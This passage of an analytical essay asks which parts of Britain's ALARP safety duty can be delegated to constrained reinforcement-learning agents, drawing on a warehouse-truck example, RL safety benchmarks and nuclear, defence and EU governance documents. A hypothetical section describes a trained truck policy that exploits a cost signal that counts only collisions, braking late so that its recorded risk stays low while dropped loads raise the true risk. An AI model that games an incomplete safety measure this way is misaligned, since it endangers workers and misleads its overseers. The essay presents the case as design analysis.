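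The conclusions about driving policy depend more on the disproportion factor. With a factor of 1, the operator would have to pay only £2 million per death prevented, and the agent's choices, C without the barrier and D with it, would be right. The operator's only failure would be the missing barrier. So if Parliament replaced gross disproportion with plain proportionality, as the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended for nuclear sites, and courts read that as a factor of 1, part of the gap in this example would disappear. With a factor of 10, the operator would have to run A without the barrier or B with it.

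Errors in the risk estimates matter just as much. If the true risks were a tenth of those in the table, every measure would cost ten times as much per death prevented. The barrier would then cost about £9.4 million per death prevented, and the operator could refuse it.

The choice of limit also matters, since a limit of 0.010 would have made the agent pick B. Someone who already knows which policy the law requires can always find a limit that selects it. But determining what the law requires means comparing costs and benefits, and the limit seemed to make that comparison unnecessary.

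A limit that falls between the expected deaths of two policies doesn't necessarily leave a margin of safety either. If the limit were 0.025 and the trucks could alternate between policies, they would do best to run C three-quarters of the time and D the rest, which brings expected deaths to exactly 0.025. This is the mixing argument from Fan and colleagues' proof.

### What trained agents do

Real training is messier than this, and agents may not drift up to their limits. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) tested six training methods on tasks built from the video game Doom. The agent sees only what a player would see. In Armament Burden, it collects weapons and incurs cost for carrying too much. In Remedy Rush, it collects health items and must avoid harmful ones. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving targets with bystanders nearby. The table gives average results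 for three of the methods at the easiest level.

| Task | Limit | Ignoring cost: reward / cost | Adjustable multiplier: reward / cost | Fixed penalty: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 9.7 / 109.3 | 9.0 / 49.8 | 5.5 / 3.7 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 50.8 / 52.4 | 38.2 / 4.9 | 28.2 / 6.8 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 78.6 / 41.1 | 43.3 / 5.0 | 68.7 / 24.0 |

The multiplier method in the table, which adjusts the penalty on cost with a controller that also responds to trends, finished within 2% of the limit in all three tasks. The simpler version finished 5% to 12% above it. Tomilin and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent can always avoid cost, so the remaining cost of 49.8 in Armament Burden was avoidable, and it was roughly what the limit allowed.

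The fixed penalty was not tied to the limit in this way. In Armament Burden it brought the cost down to 3.7 but earned over a third less reward than the multiplier method. In Collateral Damage it left the cost at nearly five times the limit. A fixed penalty can push an agent's cost well below a limit, but only if the size of the penalty suits the task.

An agent earns less reward under a tighter limit. When Tomilin and colleagues gave the simpler multiplier method stricter and looser limits, the agent followed them, and in some tasks the reward changed out of proportion to the limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of simulated robots, shows this more clearly. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. Similarly, in the warehouse, each step towards safety costs more per death prevented than the one before.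 An agent with a loose limit is therefore the most likely to leave cheap improvements untaken.

The multiplier, which sets how much weight an agent gives to harm, depends on the limit someone has chosen. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), a program learns which of several controllers to use while keeping their average overshoot within a limit. Under limits of 1, 1.5 and 2 centimetres, the average overshoot settled at the limit, although it could have been as low as 0.44 centimetres. Tightening the limit from 2 centimetres to 0.5 raised the best achievable loss, the measure of poor performance, from 0.116 to 0.292. It also raised the multiplier 55-fold, from 0.11 to 6.04, although the kind of harm was the same.

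In one CRAX task, a two-legged robot walks along a path with hazard zones under a cost limit of 25. The limit had no effect, because even a robot that ignored cost finished below it, at 15.0. A robot with a multiplier finished at 16.6, a difference well within the noise. A robot with a fixed penalty finished at 7.8 and earned about a fifth less reward than the one with the multiplier. Whether that loss of reward would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in cost depends on what the reward and the cost represent, but the multiplier gave the robot no incentive to reduce its cost further once it was under the limit.

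In two other CRAX tasks, however, a multiplier method that learns from stored experience settled at costs of 5.4 and 0.4, far below the limit of 25. It earned less reward there than the multiplier method that used most of the limit, so the extra safety probably came from imperfect learning, and an operator could lose it at the next upgrade.

Fan and colleagues propose a method to remove that kind of slack by raising an agent's safety cost whenever it is below the limit. In their navigation test, the method earned the most reward and stayed closest to the limit, while two older methods stayed well inside it. They describe this as "making fuller use of the safety budget". That is a sensible goal if the limit already marks the point where further safety isn't worth having. But if an operator has merely picked a number below HSE's upper limit, the same method will increase reward by removing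 whatever risk reduction the agent was providing by accident.

Other methods leave the reward almost unchanged until the agent is close to its limit. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on the total cost the agent expects in a run. With the paper's example settings and a limit of 25, the weight is about 0.996 at an expected cost of 20, about 0.67 at 24, zero at 25, and negative beyond that. An agent at four-fifths of its limit therefore has almost nothing to gain from being more careful.

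*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) contains the simplest example, a small decision problem in which the agent chooses between two actions, one of which can take the total cost above the limit of 0.5. The best policy within the limit picks each action half the time, which gives an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost exactly at the limit. A stricter system that blocked the risky action would miss this policy, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues count that as a weakness of such systems.

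Suppose an employer tossed a coin each morning to choose between a safe way of working and a dangerous one. The employer would have to explain why it was not reasonably practicable to use the safe way every day. A very high cost might be a good reason, but an average risk within the employer's limit would not be.

The ProSh method is more cautious than the example suggests. It tracks how much of the limit remains and mixes in the safest known action when the agent's plan would exceed that amount. Its cost stayed under the limit in four of six simulated tasks, though in two of those four only after the first few steps. ProSh is therefore better at respecting a limit, both during and after training, but it doesn't assess whether the limit was low enough.

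### Harm that the cost signal misses

A limit constrains only the harm that the cost signal records, and even carefully built benchmarks leave things out.

The overview of tasks lists the cost in Collateral Damage as harming neutral characters, but the formula counts only those the agent eliminates. At the easiest level, each bystander has 60 points of health. A rocket that wounds one without killing it adds nothing to the cost. In the CRAX task where a robot pushes a block, only the robot's contact with a hazard counts, and the block passes through hazards freely. These simplifications are reasonable in a benchmark, but in a warehouse the first would leave out every injury short of death, and the second would leave out a truck pushing a pallet into someone.

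Training can widen such a gap by favoring policies whose harms the cost signal misses. Suppose the warehouse's cost signal counts only collisions between trucks and people, and training produces a fifth policy, E. Its trucks drive fast and brake very late. They rarely hit anyone, but they sometimes throw their loads. E earns £1.095 million and has a recorded cost of 0.010 expected deaths a year, but the true figure, including deaths from falling loads, is 0.030.

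Under the limit of 0.020, the agent picks E over C because E earns £5,000 more. Under the £6 million penalty it also picks E, which scores £1.035 million against B's £1.00 million. With the true figure for expected deaths, E would score £0.915 million, lower than every option except D. The operator would record expected deaths at half the limit while the actual risk was 50% higher than under C. The duty covers falling loads as well as collisions, so good records would be a weak defence if anyone could have seen how the trucks were braking.

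Averages can also hide isolated unsafe actions, so *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes calculating a separate ceiling for each action from the remaining budget and time. These ceilings would catch a truck that drove safely all day but recklessly at one crossing, provided the cost signal recorded the recklessness, but Policy E would stay within them.

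### Would a better objective close the gap?

A machine-learning engineer could fairly reply that the warehouse company built a bad system. The company didn't have to use a limit alone. It could have added a penalty to the agent's objective for every expected death, set at the legal price, and let the agent decide whether to install the barrier. The agent would then have found the right answer by itself.

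For the warehouse as described, this is correct, but the company needs both changes:

| Objective | Agent chooses only how to drive | Agent also decides on the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.020 | C, at 0.020 expected deaths a year | C without the barrier, at 0.020 |
| Penalty of £6m per expected death | B, at 0.010 | C with the barrier, at 0.004 |

Giving the agent more options doesn't help if it has only a risk limit. The barrier costs £15,000 and would let the trucks gain £10,000 by switching to D, so the agent rejects it. If the barrier cost £8,000, the agent would buy it so that the trucks could drive faster. With the penalty, the barrier and C together score £1.051 million, the highest of the eight combinations. This is also the combination the duty requires.

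Designers already have tools for this. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which concerns agents with limited resources, distinguishes penalties that begin at the limit from those that apply to every unit used, starting with the first action. The warehouse needs the second kind.

Yu and colleagues offer an intermediate approach, a multiplier that can become positive before the agent reaches its limit. If the highest-earning runs have about the same cost as the average run, the multiplier becomes positive at roughly half the limit. On the HASARD tasks, agents trained this way earned more than the human baseline while staying within their limits in 6 of 18 settings, and in four of those they also had a lower cost than the baseline. But the early penalty mainly keeps the multiplier from fluctuating, and the multiplier is still zero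 until the cost reaches the point where the penalty begins. Yu and colleagues also prove that, with suitably matched settings, a simplified version of the method converges to the best policy at exactly the limit.

So the reply works for measures that someone has listed, priced and made available to the agent, provided the cost signal captures the harm. This arrangement is a real improvement over a limit alone, and an operator that could easily have adopted it would find it hard to explain why it didn't.

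People still have to set the £6 million figure by deciding how much disproportion is gross. A single price is also an approximation, because the disproportion factor rises with the risk. At D, each worker's yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, which is the upper limit, and HSE's old guidance for hazardous sites suggested a factor of at least 10 there. With the barrier and C, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Designers could make the price rise with the risk, but then they would have to choose a curve instead of one number.

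Listing the measures is harder. Somebody has to think of the barrier, find out what it costs and estimate how much it would help under each policy, then do the same for one-way aisles, brighter lighting, a later start for the packing shift, and moving the kettle so that nobody crosses the trucks' route to make tea. A language-model agent with the floor plan, the accident book and a supplier's catalogue might suggest most of these, and the operator would be wise to ask one, but suggesting measures is a different job from driving a truck. The suggestions reduce no risk until somebody with a budget acts on them. An operator that ignored a good one would be in a worse position than before, because it could no longer say that it hadn't known about the measure.

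The duty can also require the company to replace the agent. Suppose the company could return to human drivers, earning £1.05 million a year with 0.006 expected deaths. Compared with B, it would earn £10,000 less and prevent 0.004 deaths, valued at £8,000. The ratio of cost to benefit is 1.25, so if the barrier were impossible, the duty would require the company to bring back the drivers. An agent that only chooses how a driverless truck drives cannot select that option. A designer could include the option in a wider planning problem, but only after someone at the company had asked whether to run driverless trucks at all.

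## Which parts of ALARP can a training objective carry?

The warehouse agent picked the right policy once its operator had weighted harm correctly and made the barrier an option. Training can therefore help reduce risk, provided people prepare the task properly. Five conditions help identify when a duty holder can sensibly delegate a task to training. They are drawn from the law and the experiments described so far, and no court or regulator has adopted them.

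| Condition | What has to be true | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The agent can make the change through its own actions | A steel barrier, if the agent only steers a truck |
| Measurement | The cost signal rises whenever the harm does | A count of collisions, if loads also fall on people |
| Authority | A person who answers for the risk set the trade-off and recorded why | A penalty that an engineer left at its default value |
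| Testing | Someone other than the developers can check the result, including in difficult conditions | A failure too rare to show up in any affordable number of tests |
| Revision | The duty holder can change the setting and retrain the agent when the facts change | A policy whose supplier has gone out of business |

A task that fails one of these may still be worth giving to training, but the duty holder then has to cover the gap another way, for instance by checking separately for falling loads. Meeting all five does not discharge the duty either. The operator still answers for the result, much as a company does after hiring a good contractor.

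Testing is often the hardest condition to meet. If *n* independent tests in realistic conditions produce no failures, a standard rule of thumb gives an upper bound on the true failure rate:

```
failure rate < 3/n,  with about 95% confidence
```

Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and less than one in a million takes three million. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) put the usual target for critical computer systems at less than one failure in a billion. Engineers reach that target by combining tests with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They would trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards.

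Revising a trained model is also hard. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, commissioned a study of how operators could justify using AI on nuclear sites. The study, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), warns that even changing the order of the training data can significantly alter the resulting model. A small correction will therefore probably require validating the whole model again.

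### Where the reward sits in a safety argument

Choosing a good reward is only a small part of a safety case. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) sketches an early safety argument for agents that keep learning in use. Its top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on four others: the system's present behaviour is safe, it can change that behaviour safely as it learns, it can otherwise move safely into a restricted "fail-safe" state, and that state is itself safe. The choice of reward and cost is relevant mainly to the claims about present behaviour and learning. People have to specify what counts as acceptable, and to whom, before the argument can begin.

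Bragg and Habli ask "whose human values do we choose?" and imagine a system that could increase its safety margin by reducing people's privacy. A designer can write an answer into the reward, but someone first has to find out whether the people affected would accept it. Bragg and Habli also leave open whether it is enough for a system's benefits to outweigh its safety risks. Under the Edwards test it isn't enough, because a system can do far more good than harm and still lack a cheap precaution.

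They left the supporting evidence to later work, and it may take a long time to produce for agents that keep learning. Adelard thinks justifying such agents is likely to be infeasible in most nuclear applications, and mostly assumes that training stops before the system goes into use.

### A delivery vehicle in simulation

For agents that do stop learning, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) at the University of York developed a fuller process, AMLAS-RL. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts it from AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning, and demonstrates it on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The vehicle has one obstacle to avoid, and eight unsafe zones may damage the goods it carries. The simulator places everything at random.

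| Stage | What people do | In the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the learned part must meet | Reach the goal on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide on at most 10% of missions |
| 2. Requirements | Put them in terms the engineers can use | Flag unsafe zones and collisions as limits that conflict with reaching the goal |
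| 3. Data | Plan the training, the developers' tests and an independent verification | Use random layouts, and keep the verification plan from the developers |
| 4. Learning | Design the reward and cost, train the agent, test it and log the choices | Train for 500 episodes and test on 1,000 missions |
| 5. Verification | Look for failures independently | Run 500 random missions and 250 that start near the obstacle, and build a mathematical model from 5,000 more |
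| 6. Deployment | Test the complete system and log its errors | Not reached |

The team gives reasons for some of the requirements. A hazard study found that about 20 steps in unsafe zones could seriously endanger the goods, and a collision matters because people have to retrieve the damaged vehicle, at some risk to themselves. The team does not explain why one collision in ten missions is acceptable.

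The vehicle passed the developers' tests but failed when it started close to the obstacle:

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | No more than 20 | At most 10% |
| Developers' tests | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
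| Mathematical model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to Stage 3 to reconsider the training and test plans. This case is a good argument for independent verification, since the developers had found nothing wrong.

The passes are weaker evidence than they seem. Over 1,000 missions, chance could move the measured success rate by about three percentage points either way, so 60.2% hardly shows that the true rate is at least 60%. The team compared the limit on unsafe zones with an average, which can hide large violations. If four missions in five included 5 steps in the zones and the fifth included 60, the average would be 16, well within the limit, even though a fifth of the missions had far exceeded it.

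The measurement of risk is also incomplete. In the random verification tests, 60.8% of missions reached the goal and 5.4% ended in a collision. The remaining third ran out of energy, which the reward does not penalize. The team treated only the retrieval of damaged vehicles as dangerous, but if the unsafe zones were radioactive, retrieving an undamaged vehicle would also put someone at risk.

Even if the vehicle had passed every test, its developers would not have shown that its risk was ALARP. The requirements enter at Stage 1, and AMLAS-RL leaves their justification to the wider safety case. None of the six stages requires developers to ask whether a foam bumper, or a lower speed near obstacles, would prevent most of the collisions for very little money. This division of labour is reasonable, but a company that followed only these stages would not have addressed the central question of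 its ALARP duty.

### Does a price in code hide a value judgement?

At Stage 4 the developers wrote the reward. The vehicle earns reward by getting closer to the goal, loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone, and loses 10 for hitting the obstacle. If we ignore discounting and the reward lost when a crash ends the mission, the vehicle should accept up to 100 extra steps in unsafe zones to avoid one certain collision, or one extra step to cut the chance of a collision by one percentage point. Unsafe zones put the goods at risk, while a collision also puts the people who retrieve the vehicle at risk. In effect, the two penalties set how much risk to the goods the vehicle should accept to make staff safer, and Imrie and colleagues give no reason for either figure.

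Someone opposed to delegating the trade-off could fairly say that an engineer has made a moral choice that looks like a technical setting. The staff who fetch the vehicles may never see the number. After training, it is no longer visible, because only the weights of a neural network remain.

But human drivers make the same trade-off without recording it. A driver who cuts a corner to save ten seconds has weighed the risk against the time saved, but nobody else could say how much weight the risk got, and the driver probably couldn't either. That weight may well change towards the end of a shift. When the weight is a number in a reward function, a manager, a safety representative or an inspector can read it and object to it, and AMLAS-RL requires the developers to log it.

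The published demonstration shows how useful a written objective can be. As printed, the reward formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, so it would reward the vehicle for crashing. The conditions for the mathematical check also swap the codes for a collision and a delivery, so, read literally, they require at least 60% of missions to end in a crash. The results suggest that the software did what the team intended. A careful reader can find both errors in a few minutes, but no one can check a driver's habits this way.

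Someone has to read the written penalty, and the person who approves it has to understand what it means. A manager can't judge a penalty of 10 without knowing the scale of the other rewards, but can judge the statement "we will expose the goods for 100 more steps to avoid one collision". Training is imperfect, so someone also has to check that the finished policy makes the trade-off the penalty implies. A written penalty seems clearly better than a habit if these precautions are taken, but without them the objection is right.

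### Five tasks

The easiest task to delegate is the search for a policy that causes less harm and performs just as well. The designers hold performance at its present level and minimize the expected cost, which turns the usual training problem around:

```
minimize over π:   J_c(π)
subject to:        J_r(π) ≥ present performance
```

Unlike an agent with a risk limit, this agent always gains by reducing its expected cost, however low the cost already is. The operator gives up no performance, so there is little trade-off to set. The only sacrifice is the expense of training and testing, which would often be hard to call grossly disproportionate. Adelard sees a similar role for AI in engineering design, where it can propose many solutions for conventional software to check. Most proposals can be bad, as long as the check reliably picks out a good one.

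The evidence needed is a side-by-side test of the old and new policies. The test must include harms outside the cost signal, because the trucks may now avoid people by braking so hard that they drop their loads. The duty holder still has to decide how much performance the business needs.

Trading speed for caution at a set price takes more preparation. A truck meets thousands of situations a day, too many for a manager to decide how much it should slow down in each. Once an accountable person has set the price, training can produce a policy that makes those decisions. Adelard stresses that developers must justify the reward function by showing that the best-scoring behaviour also meets every requirement. One practical check is to slow the finished policy slightly and measure the result. If the change prevents harm for less than the set price, training has missed an improvement the operator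 had already agreed to pay for.

The duty holder still sets the price of risk, including the factor for gross disproportion. It should also keep an upper limit on the risk, because the hospital robot with a fixed penalty sped up as soon as deliveries became more valuable.

Training can only partly ensure that an agent keeps to a limit during operation, such as a maximum speed near people. A trained policy can plan ahead so that it rarely reaches the limit, but Bloomfield and Rushby would add a guard that overrides the policy. An ordinary speed governor can enforce a fixed limit, but a limit that applies only near people is harder to enforce because the guard has to recognize people and may itself need machine learning. The guard should be tested separately from the policy, and the effects of its interventions should be tested too, because a sudden stop can cause an accident.

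Adelard discusses a system that adjusts a plant's controls within a preset range in which every combination is safe. The range helps to show that the risk is tolerable, but it cannot show that the risk is ALARP because, as Adelard points out, even a random number generator would stay within it. The operator also has to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional controller. The duty holder still has to choose the limit and lower it when safer options appear. The warehouse company failed to lower its limit after it installed the barrier.

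An operator unsure how large a penalty to set can ask to see the consequences of several. The developers train a series of policies with different penalties or limits, and plot each policy's risk against its performance. For the York vehicle, they might raise the collision penalty from 10 to 20 and then to 50, and report how many more missions fail for each collision avoided. This is probably the best answer to the worry about hidden values, because a manager can weigh that trade-off and choose among the policies.

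The curve can still mislead if training went badly at the cautious end, because a poor policy makes safety appear to require more sacrifice than it does. The operator might then reject a risk reduction as grossly disproportionate when a better policy could achieve it with little sacrifice. The developers should therefore repeat the training for each point and report how much the results vary. Adelard warns that people easily rely too much on advice from AI, and a smooth curve may make this more likely. The curve also omits measures outside the agent's control, such as the steel barrier.

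Handing over when conditions leave the tested range is the hardest of these tasks to delegate, because the agent has to recognize situations unlike those it learned from. Adelard advises against relying heavily on automatic detectors of unfamiliar inputs and against treating a network's confidence score as a probability. Its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) grades AI systems partly by whether a monitor or a person could detect their failures. The grade leaves out how often the systems fail, because the failure rate may be very hard to estimate for unfamiliar inputs.

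A human supervisor may not be much help. If someone takes eight seconds to respond, a truck travelling at 2 metres per second will have covered 16 metres. Adelard notes that organizations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", who takes responsibility for problems that may be hard to spot or explain. Bragg and Habli suggest that an automated car might do better to keep control until it has slowed enough to hand over safely, but a warehouse truck can usually just stop.

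The duty holder can make the task easier by defining the tested range in terms of conditions that ordinary instruments measure, such as light and location, and by installing lamps so that the light never falls too low. The evidence should come from trials that take the agent outside the range. Testers would record how often it notices that it has left the range, how often it raises a false alarm, and how long people take to respond.

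A good place for the operator of a nuclear site to start is with the search for safer policies and the curve, because both happen before any machine moves and people can discard a bad result. ALARP arguments normally rely heavily on standards, but Adelard's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier report for ONR, found that standards lagged behind machine learning. In 2026 Adelard still considered them too immature to be a solid basis for assessment.

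ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes work with nuclear companies on two possible uses of AI. ONR expects operators to keep any added uncertainty within a risk that is demonstrably tolerable and ALARP, and suggests that extra protection may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the system better. Both uses involved classifying images rather than controlling machines, and the findings are not a formal regulatory position. An operator introducing a trained agent would still be wise to plan for the same expectation.

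| Task | What training does | Evidence needed | What stays with the duty holder | Hardest condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce risk at equal performance | Searches for safer policies | Side-by-side tests that include harms outside the cost signal | How much performance to require, and whether to adopt the new policy | Measurement |
| Trade speed for caution at a set price | Learns when to slow down | A recorded price, and a check for cheap improvements that training missed | The price, the disproportion factor and a ceiling on risk | Authority |
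| Hold a limit during operation | Plans actions that stay within it | Separate tests of the policy and the guard | The limit, and the search for reductions below it | Revision |
| Trace risk against performance | Produces a range of policies | Repeated training runs, with the variation at each point | The choice of policy, and measures missing from the curve | Reach |
| Hand over outside the tested range | Detects unfamiliar conditions, then stops or calls for help | Trials outside the range, with missed detections, false alarms and response times | The tested range, the staff and the fallback | Testing |

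## Which decisions must people keep, and how do they fail at them?

Each of those five tasks left the duty holder something to decide, such as a price, a limit or a fallback. Including those before training and after deployment, the company that runs the warehouse trucks must make seven decisions itself: define the activity and who is exposed, list measures beyond the policy, set the limit and the trade-off, judge gross disproportion, decide whether to deploy, set triggers for review, and decide when to stop. No statute lists them in this form, but the company may one day have to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable, and that will be hard if nobody remembers making one of these decisions.

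### Who is exposed, and what else could protect them

Someone must describe the activity before training can begin. If the simulator's builders modelled the 40 warehouse staff but forgot the night cleaners, the policy could meet any risk limit without anyone learning what it does near a cleaner.

The setting matters as much as the number of people. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, rates the severity of an unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot as low in a supervised assembly cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia, who may not respond to a warning. The robot and its policy could be identical in all three places. The company should therefore record who enters the area and when, and give a reason for leaving anyone out. An inspector can compare that record with the cleaners' rota.

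The steel barrier has already shown why training can't list the measures outside an agent's control. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, shows how much such measures can matter. Chambers, who works in HSE's science division but was not stating HSE policy, assessed an imaginary self-driving factory vehicle. In one scenario a person steps unexpectedly into its path, which would cause a collision once in ten years if nothing else prevented it. Four layers of protection reduce that rate:

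| Layer added | Chance that it fails when needed | Collisions a year with this layer and those above |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's own anomaly detection | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Laser scanners that force a stop | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A separate collision-avoidance system | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Fencing | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |

The target was one in a million. The last three layers cut the rate by a factor of 100,000, and no driving policy could have installed them. Multiplying the layers' reductions is valid only if the layers fail independently, and Chambers warns that nobody can assume this with AI. If the anomaly detector learned from the same data as the driving policy, both may miss the same person. The detector would then add nothing, and the vehicle would only just meet its target.

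For this decision, the record is a dated list of every measure anyone considered, including those the company rejected. *Journey to ALARP*, guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence, tells project teams that explaining "what you didn't do" is as important as stating what they decided to do. A court can test a reason for rejecting a measure, but if the measure isn't on the list, the court may conclude that nobody thought of it.

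### The limit, the trade-off and gross disproportion

The limit on harm and the weight given to harm are inputs to training. An agent that chose its own limit would have no reason to pick a strict one, because a looser limit never lowers the best reward it can earn. MOD requires a project's safety committee to set the criteria with the relevant duty holders and record them in the safety management plan.

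The record should also state the limit in terms a manager can judge. In the warehouse, a limit of 0.020 expected deaths a year means accepting one death every 50 years on average.

A computer can do the arithmetic involved in judging gross disproportion, but somebody has to defend the assumptions behind it. MOD's worked example is an accident that would kill two people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The equipment has 20 years of service left, and MOD values preventing a death at £2 million. Preventing the accident is then worth £4,000 a year, or £80,000 over the 20 years. MOD multiplies this by a disproportion factor of between 1 and 10, depending on the class of risk. In the second-highest class the factor is 6, so the team should treat any measure that costs less than £480,000 as reasonably practicable.

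One weak point is the assumption that the equipment has 20 years of service left. MOD warns that "life extension 'creep'" can invalidate an earlier analysis. Suppose the team rejects a £600,000 fix, and 15 years later the ministry extends the equipment's life by ten years. With 15 years now left, the fix is worth at most £360,000 and still looks too expensive. If the team had planned for 30 years from the start, the limit would have been £720,000 and the fix would have been compulsory. Short extensions, assessed one at a time, can therefore rule out a measure that the whole service life would have justified. The calculation is correct each time, and only someone who knows how often equipment outlives its retirement date is likely to question it. The record should therefore include the assumptions and a sensitivity analysis as well as the ratio.

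### Deploying, reviewing and stopping

Training compares ways of driving trucks, while the decision to deploy also compares using trucks with not using them. Under MOD's procedure, decision-makers first assess whether the risk is tolerable and ALARP without restricting how people use the equipment, and then whether it would be with restrictions. If it fails both tests, the activity doesn't go ahead unless not acting would be a greater danger to safety or national security. The warehouse company should be able to produce a signed and dated decision that names the alternatives, including human drivers, and any conditions, such as a speed cap for the first three months. The date matters because a court will ask what the company could have known at the time.

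After deployment, the objective stays the same while the facts change, so someone has to decide in advance which changes will reopen the assessment. A warehouse could adapt the list in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must update their report on a model if its abilities or uses change materially, if it or a similar model is involved in a serious incident or near miss, or if new developments undermine the earlier tests. If the company is changing the model, it must finish the review before releasing the new version. For the trucks, the triggers might include a supplier's fault report, a new shift pattern, and a near miss at another customer's site.

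Chambers warns that both scheduled and triggered reviews can miss risks that change gradually. As a warehouse floor wears smooth, the trucks need slightly more room to stop each month, but no single event prompts anyone to look. The company would have to track something like stopping distance continuously and decide how much change is too much. The record consists of the list of triggers, a named person for each, and a log of what followed. If a busy warehouse's log has been empty for two years, the most likely explanation is that nobody was keeping it.

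Designers can train an agent to stop when its sensors detect trouble, but many good reasons to stop arrive as an email, a complaint or a news report. Stopping also costs the company money, so an employee may hesitate to do it without permission. The company has to decide who can halt every truck at any hour without asking anyone. It should record each stop and each request to stop that a manager refused, since an investigator would probably most want to see the refusals.

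### Which of these reasons could disappear?

Some of these decisions belong with people only because AI systems are not yet good enough at them, while others would belong with people even if the company had a perfect adviser.

| Decision | Reason that would remain | Reason that better AI could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Activity and people exposed | Someone must answer for those left out | Simulators omit people and places |
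| Measures beyond the policy | The company has to pay for them and install them | The agent considers only its own actions |
| Limit and trade-off | The people exposed need someone to object to | Estimates of harm are poor |
| Gross disproportion | The duty holder has to justify its refusal | Estimates of cost and benefit are poor |
| Deployment | The company gets the benefit while others bear the risk | Tests cover too few conditions |
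| Review triggers | Someone must answer for an ignored warning | Slow changes are hard to detect |
| Stopping | The company has to accept the loss | The agent may not notice that conditions have changed |

One of the two reasons of principle in the middle column is answerability. As the law stands, a court judges the company and sometimes its managers, so one of them has to be able to explain the decision. Saying "the system recommended it" identifies where the decision came from but gives no reason to think it was right.

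The other is the consent of the people exposed, which ALARP doesn't require. A visitor knocked down by a hospital robot never agreed to its speed. Employers can offer consultation, and British law already requires them to consult their workers about health and safety. But consultation is of little use unless the person listening has the power to change the limit.

The reasons in the right-hand column may not last. If an AI system became better than the staff at estimating harm or detecting a worn floor, the company should let it do that work, and could be at fault for refusing. The company would still need somebody to act on the results.

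### Who signs

In British defence, nobody may operate equipment until its risks have been formally assessed and declared tolerable and ALARP within a chain of duty holders. The Ministry of Defence has separate steps for approving a safety case inside and outside the project. Its procedures also distinguish between three kinds of signature. Agreeing a document means confirming that it fairly describes the situation, as far as the signatory knows. Endorsing it means asserting that it meets policy and good practice, and authorising it also means accepting responsibility. This distinction prevents people from later treating a signature that only acknowledged a document as acceptance of the risk.

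The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, set out principles in 2023 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The board approves the bank's overall approach to model risk, and a named senior manager is accountable for carrying it out. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. This gives the manager a personal reason to ask awkward questions, but it may also encourage them to collect documents that would look good in their defence.

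The EU code applies to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. In Commitment 8, signatories agree to define four responsibilities for "systemic risk", which means large-scale harm from such models rather than injuries at work. They can divide the work in other ways, but the code presumes that they have complied if they follow this pattern:

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
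|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and carry out risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run the business that creates the risk |
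| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

Ownership goes to the executives who can change the product, even though they also profit from it. The other three roles exist partly because those executives have reasons to be optimistic. Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is a legal analysis of the commitment. It concentrates on the four roles because they need the most clarification, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives developers a checklist. It also covers the requirements that signatories must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a healthy risk culture. The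 resources may matter more than the titles, since a chief risk officer with no engineers and no access to the model can do little beyond signing off on decisions.

Signatories must also keep records of key decisions in case the EU's AI Office asks for them. But an organization can fill every role and keep every record without anyone seriously asking whether the system is safe.

### The Nimrod safety case

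On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaping fuel had probably ignited when it touched a hot-air duct.

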